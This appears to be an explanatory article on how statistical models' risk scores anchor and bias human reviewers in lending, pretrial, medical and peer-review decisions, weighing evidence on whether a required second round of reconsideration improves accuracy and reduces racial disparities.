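# Reconsidering a decision after seeing a model's score: does a second round of deliberation reduce anchoring and confirmation bias?

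## How a model's score sways a reviewer, and what a second round is for

Many institutions now show a statistical model's prediction to the person making a decision. A judge sees an estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, a bank employee sees an estimate of the chance that a borrower will default, and a radiologist sees a mark on the part of an X-ray that may show disease. The person, or reviewer, still makes the final decision, partly because models err and partly because the law often requires a human to decide. Experiments have found that reviewers follow some wrong predictions and reject some right ones. One proposed remedy is a second round, a required step in which the reviewer reconsiders a judgement before it becomes final. Designs range from a short enforced wait to a written justification. How much any of them can help depends on what caused the reviewer's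 error.

### Biases and reliance

Suppose a loan officer opens an application for a three-year, $15,000 loan. The file lists the applicant's income, credit history and home ownership. Above it, the screen shows the model's score, a 70% risk of default. From the file alone, the officer would have estimated the risk at 40%.

If she settles on 65% chiefly because 70 was the first number she saw, her judgement shows anchoring, which means it stays too close to a value seen or formed earlier. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes the classic demonstration from 1974. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%. The wheel carried no information,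 so any pull towards its number was an error. A credit model does carry information, so it is much harder to tell when a judgement is too close to its score. Moving from 40% to 65% may be the right response to a good model.

Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing or weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes. An officer who expects this applicant to repay may treat a steady job as decisive, two late payments as bad luck and the model's 70% as an error. The bias also operates when the model agrees with her. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, use the term "false confirmation" for cases in which an AI repeats the reviewer's mistake and so reinforces it. They cite an earlier study of doctors judging the risk of repeat ear infections, in which almost nobody revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had agreed with. Those cases made up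 two-thirds of all the study's errors.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people choose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms, listen to a scripted AI recommendation and choose again. Participants changed their answer in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed. That gap alone is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased listener would also change more answers after a contradiction. The confidence ratings are slightly stronger evidence. They rose after agreement and barely moved after contradiction, though the average mixes people who changed their answer with people who kept it.

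Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without paying enough attention to evidence against it. The officer may overlook a problem because the model raised no flag (an omission error), or adopt a wrong output without checking it (a commission error). The bias is familiar from aviation, and the EU's AI Act now requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of it. The Act describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably prone to others. They also object that the Act places this duty on the provider, while many causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system.

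*Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the research lab of France's data-protection authority, describes a December 2023 ruling on the German credit scorer SCHUFA. Bank employees formally decided on each loan, but in practice they never contested the score. The EU's Court of Justice concluded that their involvement was not meaningful and treated the score itself as an automated decision.

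Anchoring and automation bias overlap, and some researchers treat one as a form of the other, but they need different remedies. With automation bias, an officer who has skipped the file needs a reason to open it. Telling officers to read more does little about anchoring, because an officer can read every page and still estimate 65% under the influence of the model's score.

These terms describe how a reviewer reaches a judgement, whereas reliance describes what she does with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), drawing on the literature, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The same anchored officer over-relies when the model is wrong and does well when it is right, so counting errors is not enough to tell which bias produced them.

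Experimenters usually identify over-reliance by checking whether a reviewer changed her decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which a reviewer over-relies when her first decision was right, the advice was wrong and she switched. The scheme does not classify cases where her first decision and the advice agree, because she would have given the same answer without the advice. False confirmation happens in those cases, so experimenters can find little over-reliance even while people grow surer of mistakes they share with the model.

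### Two kinds of second round

Researchers use similar language for two different procedures. In the decide-first order, the loan officer reads the file and records 40%, then in the second round sees the score of 70% and may revise. In the score-first order, she sees the file and the score together and records, say, 60%. In the second round, already knowing the score, she must reconsider that 60% before the bank acts on it.

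The difference affects how well the evidence applies to practice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used the decide-first order (4 used simultaneous display, and some of those used both). Experimenters like the decide-first order because a recorded first answer makes any change visible. Yet *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes simply showing the score next to the case as the typical arrangement for risk assessments. Most research on reliance thus studies a procedure that many working systems do not use.

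If the officer decides before seeing the model's score, the score cannot influence that first judgement, but she can still anchor on the 40% she recorded. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared the two orders in five studies. In several of these, participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph, and the advice was a figure drawn from other people's guesses. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the work, people who guessed first followed the advice when it was close to their own guess and tended to ignore it when it was far away.

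Ignoring distant advice is often sensible. If the man in the photograph looks 40 and the advice is 20, the advice is probably wrong. But a reviewer with this habit will also discard good advice when their own first answer is far off. Barot, summarising earlier experiments, notes that people have the most accuracy to gain in disagreements, and warns that a reviewer who has already decided may find it "costly" to change.

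Rader and colleagues' results still favoured deciding first overall. In an experiment with 1,232 people guessing ages from photographs of faces, some received deliberately bad advice, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. Those who saw the advice first anchored on it and were less accurate than those who guessed first. They also did worse with good advice, because they tended to start from the suggested number and push away from it. Both orders beat having no advice. In this task, then, people did better anchoring on their own guess than on the advice. However, almost anyone can make a decent unaided guess at an age, which favours deciding first. A person with no feel for default risk would anchor on a much worse first guess.

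Reconsidering a score-first judgement is harder, because the officer has no independent estimate to return to. The score has already influenced her 60%. She may also now regard 60% as her own view, in which case confirmation bias favours the score by making the late payments look decisive and the steady job irrelevant.

Whether a pause or a second look can undo anchoring depends on why it happens. On one account, people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but adjustment takes effort and they stop too soon. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, adopt that account, which is why they tested extra time as a remedy. But Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 people and could not confirm its prediction that less time draws estimates closer to an anchor. On a rival account, selective accessibility,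 people use the evidence that fits the anchor and leave the rest aside. If that is right, ten more seconds spent on the same evidence will change little, and a useful second round has to bring in the evidence that the officer passed over.

### Measuring the influence of a score

When estimates are numbers, researchers can compute how far a score moved a reviewer. Green and Chen use the formula

I = (final estimate − own estimate) / (score − own estimate)

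The result is the influence of the score, I, which other authors call the weight of advice. If the officer's own estimate is 40%, the score is 70% and her final estimate is 52%, she has moved 12 of the 30 points between her estimate and the score, so I = 12/30 = 0.4. A value of 0 means that she ignored the score, 0.5 that she gave it the same weight as her own estimate, and 1 that she adopted it. A final estimate of 34% would give −0.2 because she moved away from the score, and one of 76% would give 1.2 because she moved past it.

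The formula is unstable when the two starting numbers are close. If a reviewer's own estimate is 40% and the model's score is 42%, moving one point toward the score yields 0.5. If the numbers are identical, the formula divides by zero. Green and Chen therefore drop all cases with a gap below 5 points. Other researchers clip results to between 0 and 1, which hides cases where people moved away from the advice or past it.

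In the score-first order, the reviewer also makes no unaided estimate to put into the formula. Green and Chen instead use the average estimate of other participants who judged the same case without a score. This is reasonable across hundreds of people but unreliable for any one of them, because an officer whose unaided estimate would have been 60% anyway will appear to have moved towards the score. Values of I from the two orders are therefore not strictly comparable.

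People generally move only part of the way towards advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a typical weight of about 0.3 for advice in general and report a higher one from their own experiment, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A regression gave the experts' own earlier estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. The second weight probably overstates the AI's influence somewhat, because the experts and the model were assessing the same tissue, and a careful second estimate would have moved towards an accurate model's even if the experts hadn't seen it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, also found partial movement. Participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio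 was clearly the better one revised it as much as others did, but less of their revision went towards the AI's recommendation, so a second round can produce plenty of revision without much use of the advice.

Whether any of these numbers is too high or too low depends on how accurate the officer and the model are. If their errors are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the most accurate mixture gives the score a weight equal to the officer's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If both are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5. If her typical error is twice the model's, her error variance is four times as large and the weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. An influence of 0.4 would then mean that she gives her own first answer too much weight. A second round that lowered the figure further would count as a success against anchoring on the score, but it would make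 her lending decisions worse.

For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their answer to match the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this measure, like the weight of advice, shows how much people rely on an AI, but that it is harder to judge whether their reliance is appropriate. For example, Rosbach and colleagues also sorted the pathologists' estimates by whether they fell above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 judgements, correcting an error in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The study reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the denominator includes every judgement, even those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so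 the rate among cases where this error was possible must be higher. On average, the AI did make the experts' percentage estimates more accurate.

### A reviewer with biased weights

Rastogi and colleagues present a small mathematical model that describes anchoring on a score and confirmation bias in one equation. The equation uses odds, so a 75% chance of default becomes 3 (three to one), a 50% chance becomes 1 and a 25% chance becomes 1/3.

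A reviewer who decides between "default" and "repay" has three things to go on. She has prior odds, which express her belief before she opens the file. She has the case data, which she converts into a ratio: how much more likely is a file like this among people who default than among people who repay? And she has the AI's output, which she converts in the same way. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, combines them by multiplication. The biased version raises each factor to a power:

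posterior odds = (case-data ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

She chooses "default" if the result is above 1. When α, β and γ all equal 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A power above 1 exaggerates a factor, and a power between 0 and 1 weakens it. Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring on the AI as β above 1 and confirmation bias as γ above 1.

Anchoring can change the officer's decision. Suppose she starts with even odds of default. The file is three times as likely for someone who repays, a ratio of 1/3, and the model's warning is twice as likely for someone who defaults, a ratio of 2. Without bias, the posterior odds are 1 × 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, a 40% chance of default, and she approves the loan. With β = 2, the warning counts as 2² = 4, so the same file and warning give odds of 4/3, a 57% chance of default, and she refuses.

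For confirmation bias, suppose the officer starts with a favourable view of such applicants, with prior odds of default of 1/3. The file and the model now both point to default, each with a ratio of 2. An unbiased officer reaches odds of 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/3, again a 57% probability of default, and refuses. With γ = 2, the prior odds shrink to 1/9 and the final odds fall to 4/9, or 31%, so the biased officer approves even though both pieces of evidence point to default.

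In the model, deciding first replaces one anchor with another, because the officer's recorded answer serves as her prior when the score arrives. Suppose she put the chance of default at 40%, which is odds of 2/3, and the score carries a likelihood ratio of 2. Proper updating gives odds of 4/3, so she refuses the loan. If she gives her first answer double weight, the odds are (2/3)² × 2 = 8/9, or a 47% chance of default, and she stays with "repay". Deciding first therefore guards against putting too much weight on the score (a large β) but leaves her open to putting too much on her first answer (a large γ).

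The equation makes two simplifications. It treats confirmation bias as an overweighted starting belief, but people also search for and interpret evidence selectively. Rastogi and colleagues represent selective use of the data with α instead, so real confirmation bias may involve both powers. The equation also assumes that, for a given verdict, the reviewer sees the file and the AI's output as independent. But a credit model computes its score from the file. If an officer marks an applicant down for low income, and again for a score that is high because of that low income, she counts the same fact twice even when β is exactly 1. The right weight for her would be lower unless the model predicts better from the file than she does, which is usually why lenders buy one.

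### When a second round pays off

A second round that makes reviewers more sceptical will usually cost something, because they will reject some good advice along with the bad. Rastogi and colleagues write the accuracy of a two-option decision as the sum of two parts, and a break-even condition follows from it. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The reviewer is correct when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice:

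accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (1 − share of wrong advice followed)

Now add a second round that cuts the following of wrong advice by x percentage points and the following of right advice by y points. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a)x − ay

and it improves only if y is smaller than x(1 − a)/a. Take an AI that is right 75% of the time and a second round that cuts the following of wrong advice by 16 points. In 1,000 cases the AI errs 250 times, and the second round prevents 40 of the resulting mistakes. The AI is right in the other 750, and a loss of about 5.3 points there creates 40 new mistakes and wipes out the gain. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same 16 points prevent only 8 mistakes, and a loss of about 0.8 points cancels them.

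| Share of cases in which the AI is right | Mistakes prevented per 1,000 cases when x = 16 points | Value of y at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 16 points |
| 75% | 40 | 5.3 points |
| 90% | 16 | 1.8 points |
| 95% | 8 | 0.8 points |
| 99% | 1.6 | 0.16 points |

Whether a second round improves decisions depends on how much more it reduces reliance on wrong advice than on right advice. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the second round must lower the rate at which reviewers follow wrong advice by more than three times as many percentage points as it lowers the rate for right advice. At 95% accuracy, it must lower it by more than 19 times as many. If both rates fall equally, the second round breaks even only when the AI is right half the time. A reported fall in over-reliance therefore doesn't show that decisions improved unless the experiment also reports how much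 less often reviewers followed right advice.

The condition gives all mistakes equal weight, but in many settings some do more harm than others. If wrongly following the AI does ten times the harm of wrongly rejecting it, the limit on y at 95% accuracy rises from 0.8 to 8.4 points, and a second round becomes worthwhile even if it is fairly poor at separating right advice from wrong. A second round helps less when there are more than two options, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still pick another wrong one.

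An institution can also influence the value of a, which is the model's accuracy on the cases that go to a second round, by choosing those cases. Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the tenth of files where its confidence is lowest. A bank that interrupts its officers only on those files can tolerate a loss of 10.7 points there, provided that the model's confidence tracks its errors.

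## What a second look does on its own

A second round can meet the break-even condition only if people can improve their judgement by thinking again. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested this with used cars, written patient cases, scientific papers and apartment prices. In most of their experiments no model gave advice, so any improvement had to come from the reconsideration itself or from a prompt or evidence the experimenters added. Designers of second rounds for AI advice have since borrowed several of these procedures.

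### Arguing against the anchor

"Consider the opposite" is an instruction to list reasons why a figure or a belief might be wrong. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) tested it on 60 experienced car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked what the car was worth. He told half of the experts that he thought it should sell for about 5,000 German marks, and the other half about 2,800, then asked whether that was too high or too low. Some experts gave their own estimate straight away. He told the others that a friend had called the high price too high, or the low price too low, and asked them for reasons against his price before they gave an estimate.

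Experts who went straight to an estimate valued the car at 3,563 marks on average if they had heard 5,000 and at 2,520 if they had heard 2,800, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among those who first argued against the price, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. One extra question removed about two-thirds of the anchoring, although that fraction is imprecise because each group had 15 experts.

Mussweiler and Strack had predicted this from the selective-accessibility account of anchoring. A mechanic who wonders whether the car is worth 5,000 marks tests the idea by recalling facts that would make it true. Those facts are still fresh when he names his own price, so however hard he tries, he works from mostly facts that support that figure. Asking him for objections brings the missing facts to mind. There is some evidence for this, since experts who listed more objections to the 5,000 marks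 tended to name lower prices, but the correlation was modest (−0.39) and there was no reliable correlation for the low anchor.

On this account, the kind of reason people give should matter. Mussweiler and Strack describe an earlier experiment in which people saw an arbitrary number and then estimated a Republican's chance of winning the next US presidential election. Those who first wrote down a reason that fitted the number stayed anchored on it, but those who wrote down a reason against it did not. If a second round only asks a loan officer to justify her decision, she may therefore go back over the evidence that the score had already brought to mind.

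One weakness of the car experiment is that the friend's remark was itself a second opinion on the price. A follow-up with 31 students avoided this by using anchors that the students believed to be random. The students estimated the chances of two political events, some after listing three arguments for or three against. Arguments for an event raised the estimates and arguments against lowered them, by roughly similar amounts after a high anchor and a low one. Listing arguments therefore offsets an anchor only if the arguments shift the estimate in the opposite direction, and even then not necessarily by the right amount.

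Mussweiler and Strack concede in a footnote that considering the opposite can distort a judgement that was already accurate, and their own figures may include an example. An independent expert valued the Opel at between 3,300 marks (what a dealer would pay) and 4,500 (what a dealer would charge). The mechanics and dealers who heard 5,000 and answered at once gave estimates that averaged within that range, while those who first argued against 5,000 averaged below it. The exercise also reduced anchoring after the low anchor, but there it brought the average closer to the range.

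General warnings have worked less well than specific counterarguments. In a 1996 study that Mussweiler and Strack cite, psychologists told people about anchoring and which way it would push them, and the effect did not shrink. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, tested a workshop of two to three hours on cognitive biases, including anchoring. Of the 410 developers in the study, 118 had just attended it. The developers were asked whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project or, in the other group, fewer than 200, and then asked for an estimate. The two anchors pushed estimates 1.19 standard deviations apart, but only 0.72 apart among the developers who had attended the workshop. After the high anchor, the median estimate was 100 lines per hour without the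 workshop and 30 with it. After the low anchor, it was 10 either way.

That is a large difference, but it is hard to say how much of it the workshop caused. Shepperd and colleagues assigned the anchors at random but not the workshop, and the trained developers came largely from different companies and countries than the untrained ones. The test also came minutes after a lesson on the same trick it used. Nobody knew how productive the developers actually were, so 30 may have been a better or worse answer than 100.

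### Second looks at a diagnosis

Written medical cases have a known right answer, so researchers can count how many revisions helped. In Hamilton, Ontario, 47 residents (doctors in specialist training) read 16 such cases under time pressure and named a diagnosis for each. They then went through all 16 again, having been told to reconsider the evidence before confirming or changing their answer. They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%, and the number of fully correct ones rose from 309 to 322.

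The residents had some sense of which diagnoses they had got wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, the diagnoses they changed had originally averaged 0.64, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. The changes raised the 0.64 to 0.90. But the residents kept more than four-fifths of their completely wrong diagnoses, and the average score over all cases rose only from 1.20 to 1.22. The researchers concluded that a second look was not enough, because a doctor who doesn't know a disease well enough to recognise it the first time will usually miss it again.

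A simpler explanation is that the residents barely looked the second time, spending 17 seconds on a case compared with 97 the first time. However, on the second pass, a random half of the residents could reread the whole case, while the rest saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the whole case changed more diagnoses but were no more accurate, which gives the researchers' view some support.

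Structured reflection involves much more than a bare invitation to look again. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a procedure in which the doctor gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect if it were right but that are absent. She then names alternative diagnoses and repeats the exercise for each. Two recent reviews placed this procedure among the most effective interventions for improving diagnosis. However, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, found that reflection helped with complex, unusual cases but made no difference to simple ones.

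A second look also seems able to correct a known bias. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents in Rotterdam first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases and then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled the earlier ones but involved different diseases. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these lookalikes and 2.19 on the others, which suggests that the disease they had just read about came to mind too easily. When they returned to the lookalikes with structured reflection, their score rose to 2.03. First-year residents, who had not shown the bias, also improved, from 2.03 to 2.31. But nobody took a second look without the structure, so the improvement could have come from simply returning to the case.

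In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues compared a second look with and without instructions. They gave eight difficult cases to 167 physicians in Bern who had just sat their board exam in internal medicine. After a quick first diagnosis, every physician saw each case again. One group had no further instructions, and the other three had to write down findings that supported their diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both. The average score across all groups rose from 0.22 to 0.26, where 1 is a perfect score. It rose from 0.21 to 0.23 in the group without instructions, from 0.24 to 0.31 among those who listed supporting findings, from 0.22 to 0.26 among those who listed contradicting findings, and from 0.19 to 0.25 among those who listed both.

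The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt beats a bare second look, though it doesn't rule out a modest advantage. Surprisingly, listing evidence for one's own diagnosis did at least as well as the other exercises. It should have been the least useful if confirmation bias had caused most of these errors. Mamede and colleagues suggest that reflection helps mainly by making doctors notice findings they had overlooked or misread, and a doctor looking for supporting evidence may notice those too.

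The prompts in Bern were also much less demanding than full structured reflection. Physicians spent about two minutes on the second look (79 seconds without a prompt). In earlier studies, the full procedure took five to seven minutes per case and raised accuracy by 40% or more. It also requires doctors to generate rival diagnoses, which nobody in Bern had to do. That step may be what improves accuracy, but researchers have not separated its effect from that of the extra time. Mamede and colleagues consider the full procedure too slow for ordinary practice. Medical teachers had long promoted quicker mental checks under the name "cognitive forcing", a term that researchers later applied to AI advice.

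A doctor who receives a referral letter naming a disease is in a similar position to a reviewer who sees a model's score, because the suggestion may be right or wrong. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic training, describes a study of residents who diagnosed written cases with such referrals. Reflection reduced the share of misleading referral diagnoses they confirmed from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the referral was correct, residents who reflected were also more accurate (62.0% against 49.1%). A second round that weakens bad suggestions without weakening good ones would pass the break-even test at any level of accuracy. However, the residents who rejected a misleading diagnosis did not necessarily find the right one.

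### Anchoring on one's own first score

The residents in Hamilton kept 92% of their diagnoses, which could mean either that they anchored on their first answers or that they saw no good reason to change them. Computer scientists have the same argument about peer review, where authors complain that scores hardly change after they reply to reviewers' criticisms. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues found a way to tell the two explanations apart.

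In one experiment, 108 researchers, most of them doctoral students, reviewed the same invented paper. Half saw its main result as an animated graph, in which the paper's method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the graph frozen on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02. After this second group submitted its scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise. Without anchoring, their revised scores should match those of the reviewers who saw the working graph from the start.

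After the second round, the average scores of reviewers who saw the frozen graph were close to those of the comparison group. Their average rating for the quality of the paper's evidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 1.91 to 2.39, compared with 2.35 in the comparison group. Their average overall score, out of 10, rose from 5.52 to 5.91, compared with 6.04. Because 39 of these 54 reviewers left their overall score unchanged, the result suggests that a second round can bring a group's average close to the comparison group's even when most members don't change their scores.

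The evidence is firmer for the first of these scores. The frozen graph had lowered overall scores by only half a point, and the margin of error around the final comparison includes a difference that large, so the trial cannot rule out substantial anchoring on the overall score. The trial also made changing one's mind unusually easy, because the new evidence was plain, no colleagues were watching, and the technical fault meant that nobody had to admit a mistake. A loan officer who has put 40% on file and then sees a model's unexplained 70% has much less evidence to judge by and may have more to lose by changing the figure.

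### Rereading compared with new information

*(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain second look with second looks that brought in something new. The 643 participants, recruited online, first saw ten New York apartments with their listing prices as practice. They then estimated the prices of 30 more from details such as floor area and monthly fees, and each person reviewed those estimates in one of five ways.

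One group reviewed the apartments again one at a time. A second did the same with a statistical model's estimate on the screen. A third reviewed random pairs side by side. For the other two groups, an algorithm picked pairs that the participant had probably put in the wrong order. The algorithm was trained on 800 other people's judgements of which apartment in a pair cost more, without any price data. One of these two groups was also told how most people would rank each pair.

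| Second round | Estimates changed | Average change | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | $65,000 | $8,000 (not significant) |
| Random pairs | 29% | $77,000 | under $1,000 (not significant) |
| Pairs picked by the algorithm | 39% | $121,000 | $33,000 |
| Picked pairs, with most people's ranking | 43% | $115,000 | $28,000 |
| One by one, with the model's estimate | 67% | $179,000 | $105,000 |

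People who only reread their estimates changed more than a quarter of them. They moved their estimates by an average of $65,000 but finished only about $8,000 closer to the real prices, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Some estimates got better and others got worse, so most of the movement cancelled out. When people could see the model's estimate, they moved theirs by $179,000 and finished $105,000 closer. The dollar figures are averages over all 30 apartments, including those that never came up in the pairs.

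Participants who reviewed the picked pairs saw no prices, and one group got no hint of why they were looking at these particular apartments. But the choice of pair was itself informative, because the algorithm's rankings matched the order of the real prices 88.5% of the time. Telling participants how most people ranked the pair produced no measurable further gain, perhaps because they could guess the ranking once they saw the two apartments together. Comparison alone can't explain the gain, since random pairs produced none. An institution could use the same idea to send reviewers back to their most doubtful judgements without showing them an answer, though this would take time. People took longer to review the picked pairs than to make their original estimates, whereas rereading one by one was quicker.

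The model's advantage also depended on the task. Its estimates were off by about $143,000 on average, which was accurate enough to help amateurs who tended to guess too low. In a pilot on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used a model that was right only 58% of the time. Its advice did not make people's answers significantly more consistent with one another, and it often led them away from correct answers.

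## Predicting twice: pretrial release and loan risk scores

In 2019, Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo tested whether the risk scores that some American courts use act as anchors. They showed crowdworkers descriptions of 40 real defendants from Florida and asked them to rate each one's risk of reoffending. Each description came with an altered risk score from COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool. One group saw every score lowered by three points on a ten-point scale, and another saw every score raised by three (within the limits of the scale). The first group's average rating was 3.88, and the second's was 5.96.

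Both groups judged the same people, so the gap must have come from the scores they saw. The participants had no way of knowing that the scores were wrong, and anyone who gave a genuine score sensible weight would have moved too, so the gap doesn't show that they were careless. In a companion experiment, genuine scores did not improve people's yes-or-no predictions, which were right 54.2% of the time without the score and 51.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time.

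### Predict, see the score, predict again

Green and Chen tested whether a second prediction would help. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit 1,156 people to judge defendants awaiting trial and 732 to judge loan applicants. Each participant read 40 short profiles drawn from real cases and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that the defendant would be rearrested or miss court, or that the borrower would default. Green and Chen trained a model for each task, and the pretrial model was about as accurate as the tools courts use.

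They randomly assigned participants to six conditions. One group never saw a score. A second saw the model's score next to the profile, the score-first order. Three more groups also saw the score from the start, each with one addition: an answer form already filled in with the model's figure, an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the score, or the true outcome of each case after they answered. The last group, called "Update", used the decide-first order.

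Green and Chen graded every prediction with a version of the Brier score:

points = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a participant gives a borrower a 30% chance of default, she scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 points if the borrower repays and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if he defaults. If she believes the risk is 30%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 points for saying so, compared with 0.75 for answering 50% and 0.70 for answering 0%. The rule rewards honest estimates, and participants could earn a bonus of up to $2 from it.

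| Prediction | Average points, pretrial | Average points, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score shown | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Score shown with the case, true outcome afterwards | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Update, first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Update, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Update did best in both settings, but only by 0.008 points over the ordinary score-first display for pretrial cases and 0.011 for loans. The pre-filled form and the explanation did not differ reliably from the ordinary display. The evidence for Update's lead is not strong, because the p-values were 0.041 and 0.019 and Green and Chen compared four designs with the ordinary display in each setting. The conditions ranked in much the same order for defendants and borrowers, which gives the result some support.

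Green and Chen also report a "gain", which puts each condition on a scale where 0 is the unaided group and 1 is the model alone:

gain = (condition's average − unaided average) / (model's average − unaided average)

For Update in the pretrial setting, this is (0.782 − 0.750)/(0.803 − 0.750), or about 0.60. The published figures are 0.603 for Update and 0.464 for the ordinary display in the pretrial setting, and 0.821 and 0.682 for loans. One can therefore describe Update's pretrial advantage over the ordinary display as a 30% larger gain or as a 1% better Brier score. The first percentage is much larger because the model was not much better than unaided people.

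The averages that constant guesses would earn show how little room there was for improvement. Answering 50% to every case would average exactly 0.75, the same as the unaided pretrial group. In the samples, 32.3% of defendants broke the terms of their release and 26% of borrowers defaulted, so answering 30% every time would have averaged about 0.781 for defendants and 0.806 for borrowers. Participants who saw the score with the case did slightly worse than that in both settings, while those in Update matched it for defendants and did slightly better for borrowers.

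### What the second prediction contributed

Green and Chen's own results make it hard to accept that Update's lead shows people anchor less on a score when they decide first.

Participants in Update made their first predictions from the profile alone, as the unaided group did. Those predictions averaged 0.772 for defendants, against the unaided group's 0.750, and 0.799 for borrowers, against 0.757. About two-thirds of Update's advantage over the unaided group in the pretrial setting, and three-quarters in the loan setting, was therefore present before participants saw the score for the case. Green and Chen think participants had learned from the scores on earlier cases. First predictions improved over the 40 pretrial cases, and for loans they improved sharply after the first case. People in the score-first order saw the same scores and could also have learned from them, but someone who has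 just predicted 70% may learn more from a score of 30% than someone who sees the score before forming a view.

Participants predicted best in the conditions where they most often gave exactly the model's figure, which suggests that staying too close to the score was not their main mistake. The model predicted better than they did, so most of them could have improved by following it more. For example, in the pretrial setting, the group that learned the true outcomes matched the model's figure in 42.9% of first predictions and in an average of 26.4% of later ones. After seeing that each defendant either did or did not break the rules, many began to answer 0% or 100%, and the group ended up predicting no better than people who had never seen a score.

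Update also did not help people tell good scores from bad ones. The score influenced them no more when the model's prediction turned out well than when it turned out badly. In the loan version, the more confident participants performed worse. In both settings, participants who happened to get cases the model predicted well rated it as less accurate than other participants did.

This was a hard test to pass, however, because participants had almost no independent evidence with which to catch an error. Loan participants saw the same seven facts that the model used, and pretrial participants saw the model's five facts plus the defendant's race and gender. Also, a well-founded estimate of 30% counts as a bad prediction whenever the borrower happens to default, which participants could not have foreseen from the profile. A judge or loan officer with information that the model lacks would have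 more evidence to consider in a second round.

### Race and the influence of the score

Update had a much larger effect on the difference in how people treated black and white defendants. Green and Chen looked at cases in which the model's score was higher than people's unaided estimate. In the ordinary score-first display, the influence of the score was 0.50 for black defendants, meaning that people moved halfway to the model's figure, and 0.12 for white defendants. This gap of 0.38 fell to 0.07 in Update, a reduction of 81.5%.

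The remaining 0.07 was still statistically significant. There was also a gap of 0.05 when the model's score was lower than people's own estimate, with the score reducing predicted risk more for white defendants. This gap was statistically significant only in the Update condition.

Some of the 81.5% may come from how Green and Chen measured influence, since their starting point differed between the two orders. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing final predictions directly with the model's score in every condition. In the ordinary display, people's deviations from the score were 2.3 percentage points harsher for black defendants than for white ones, compared with 0.6 points in Update. That supports a real reduction, although such a gap also tends to shrink when people stay closer to the score.

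### The same comparison with a different result

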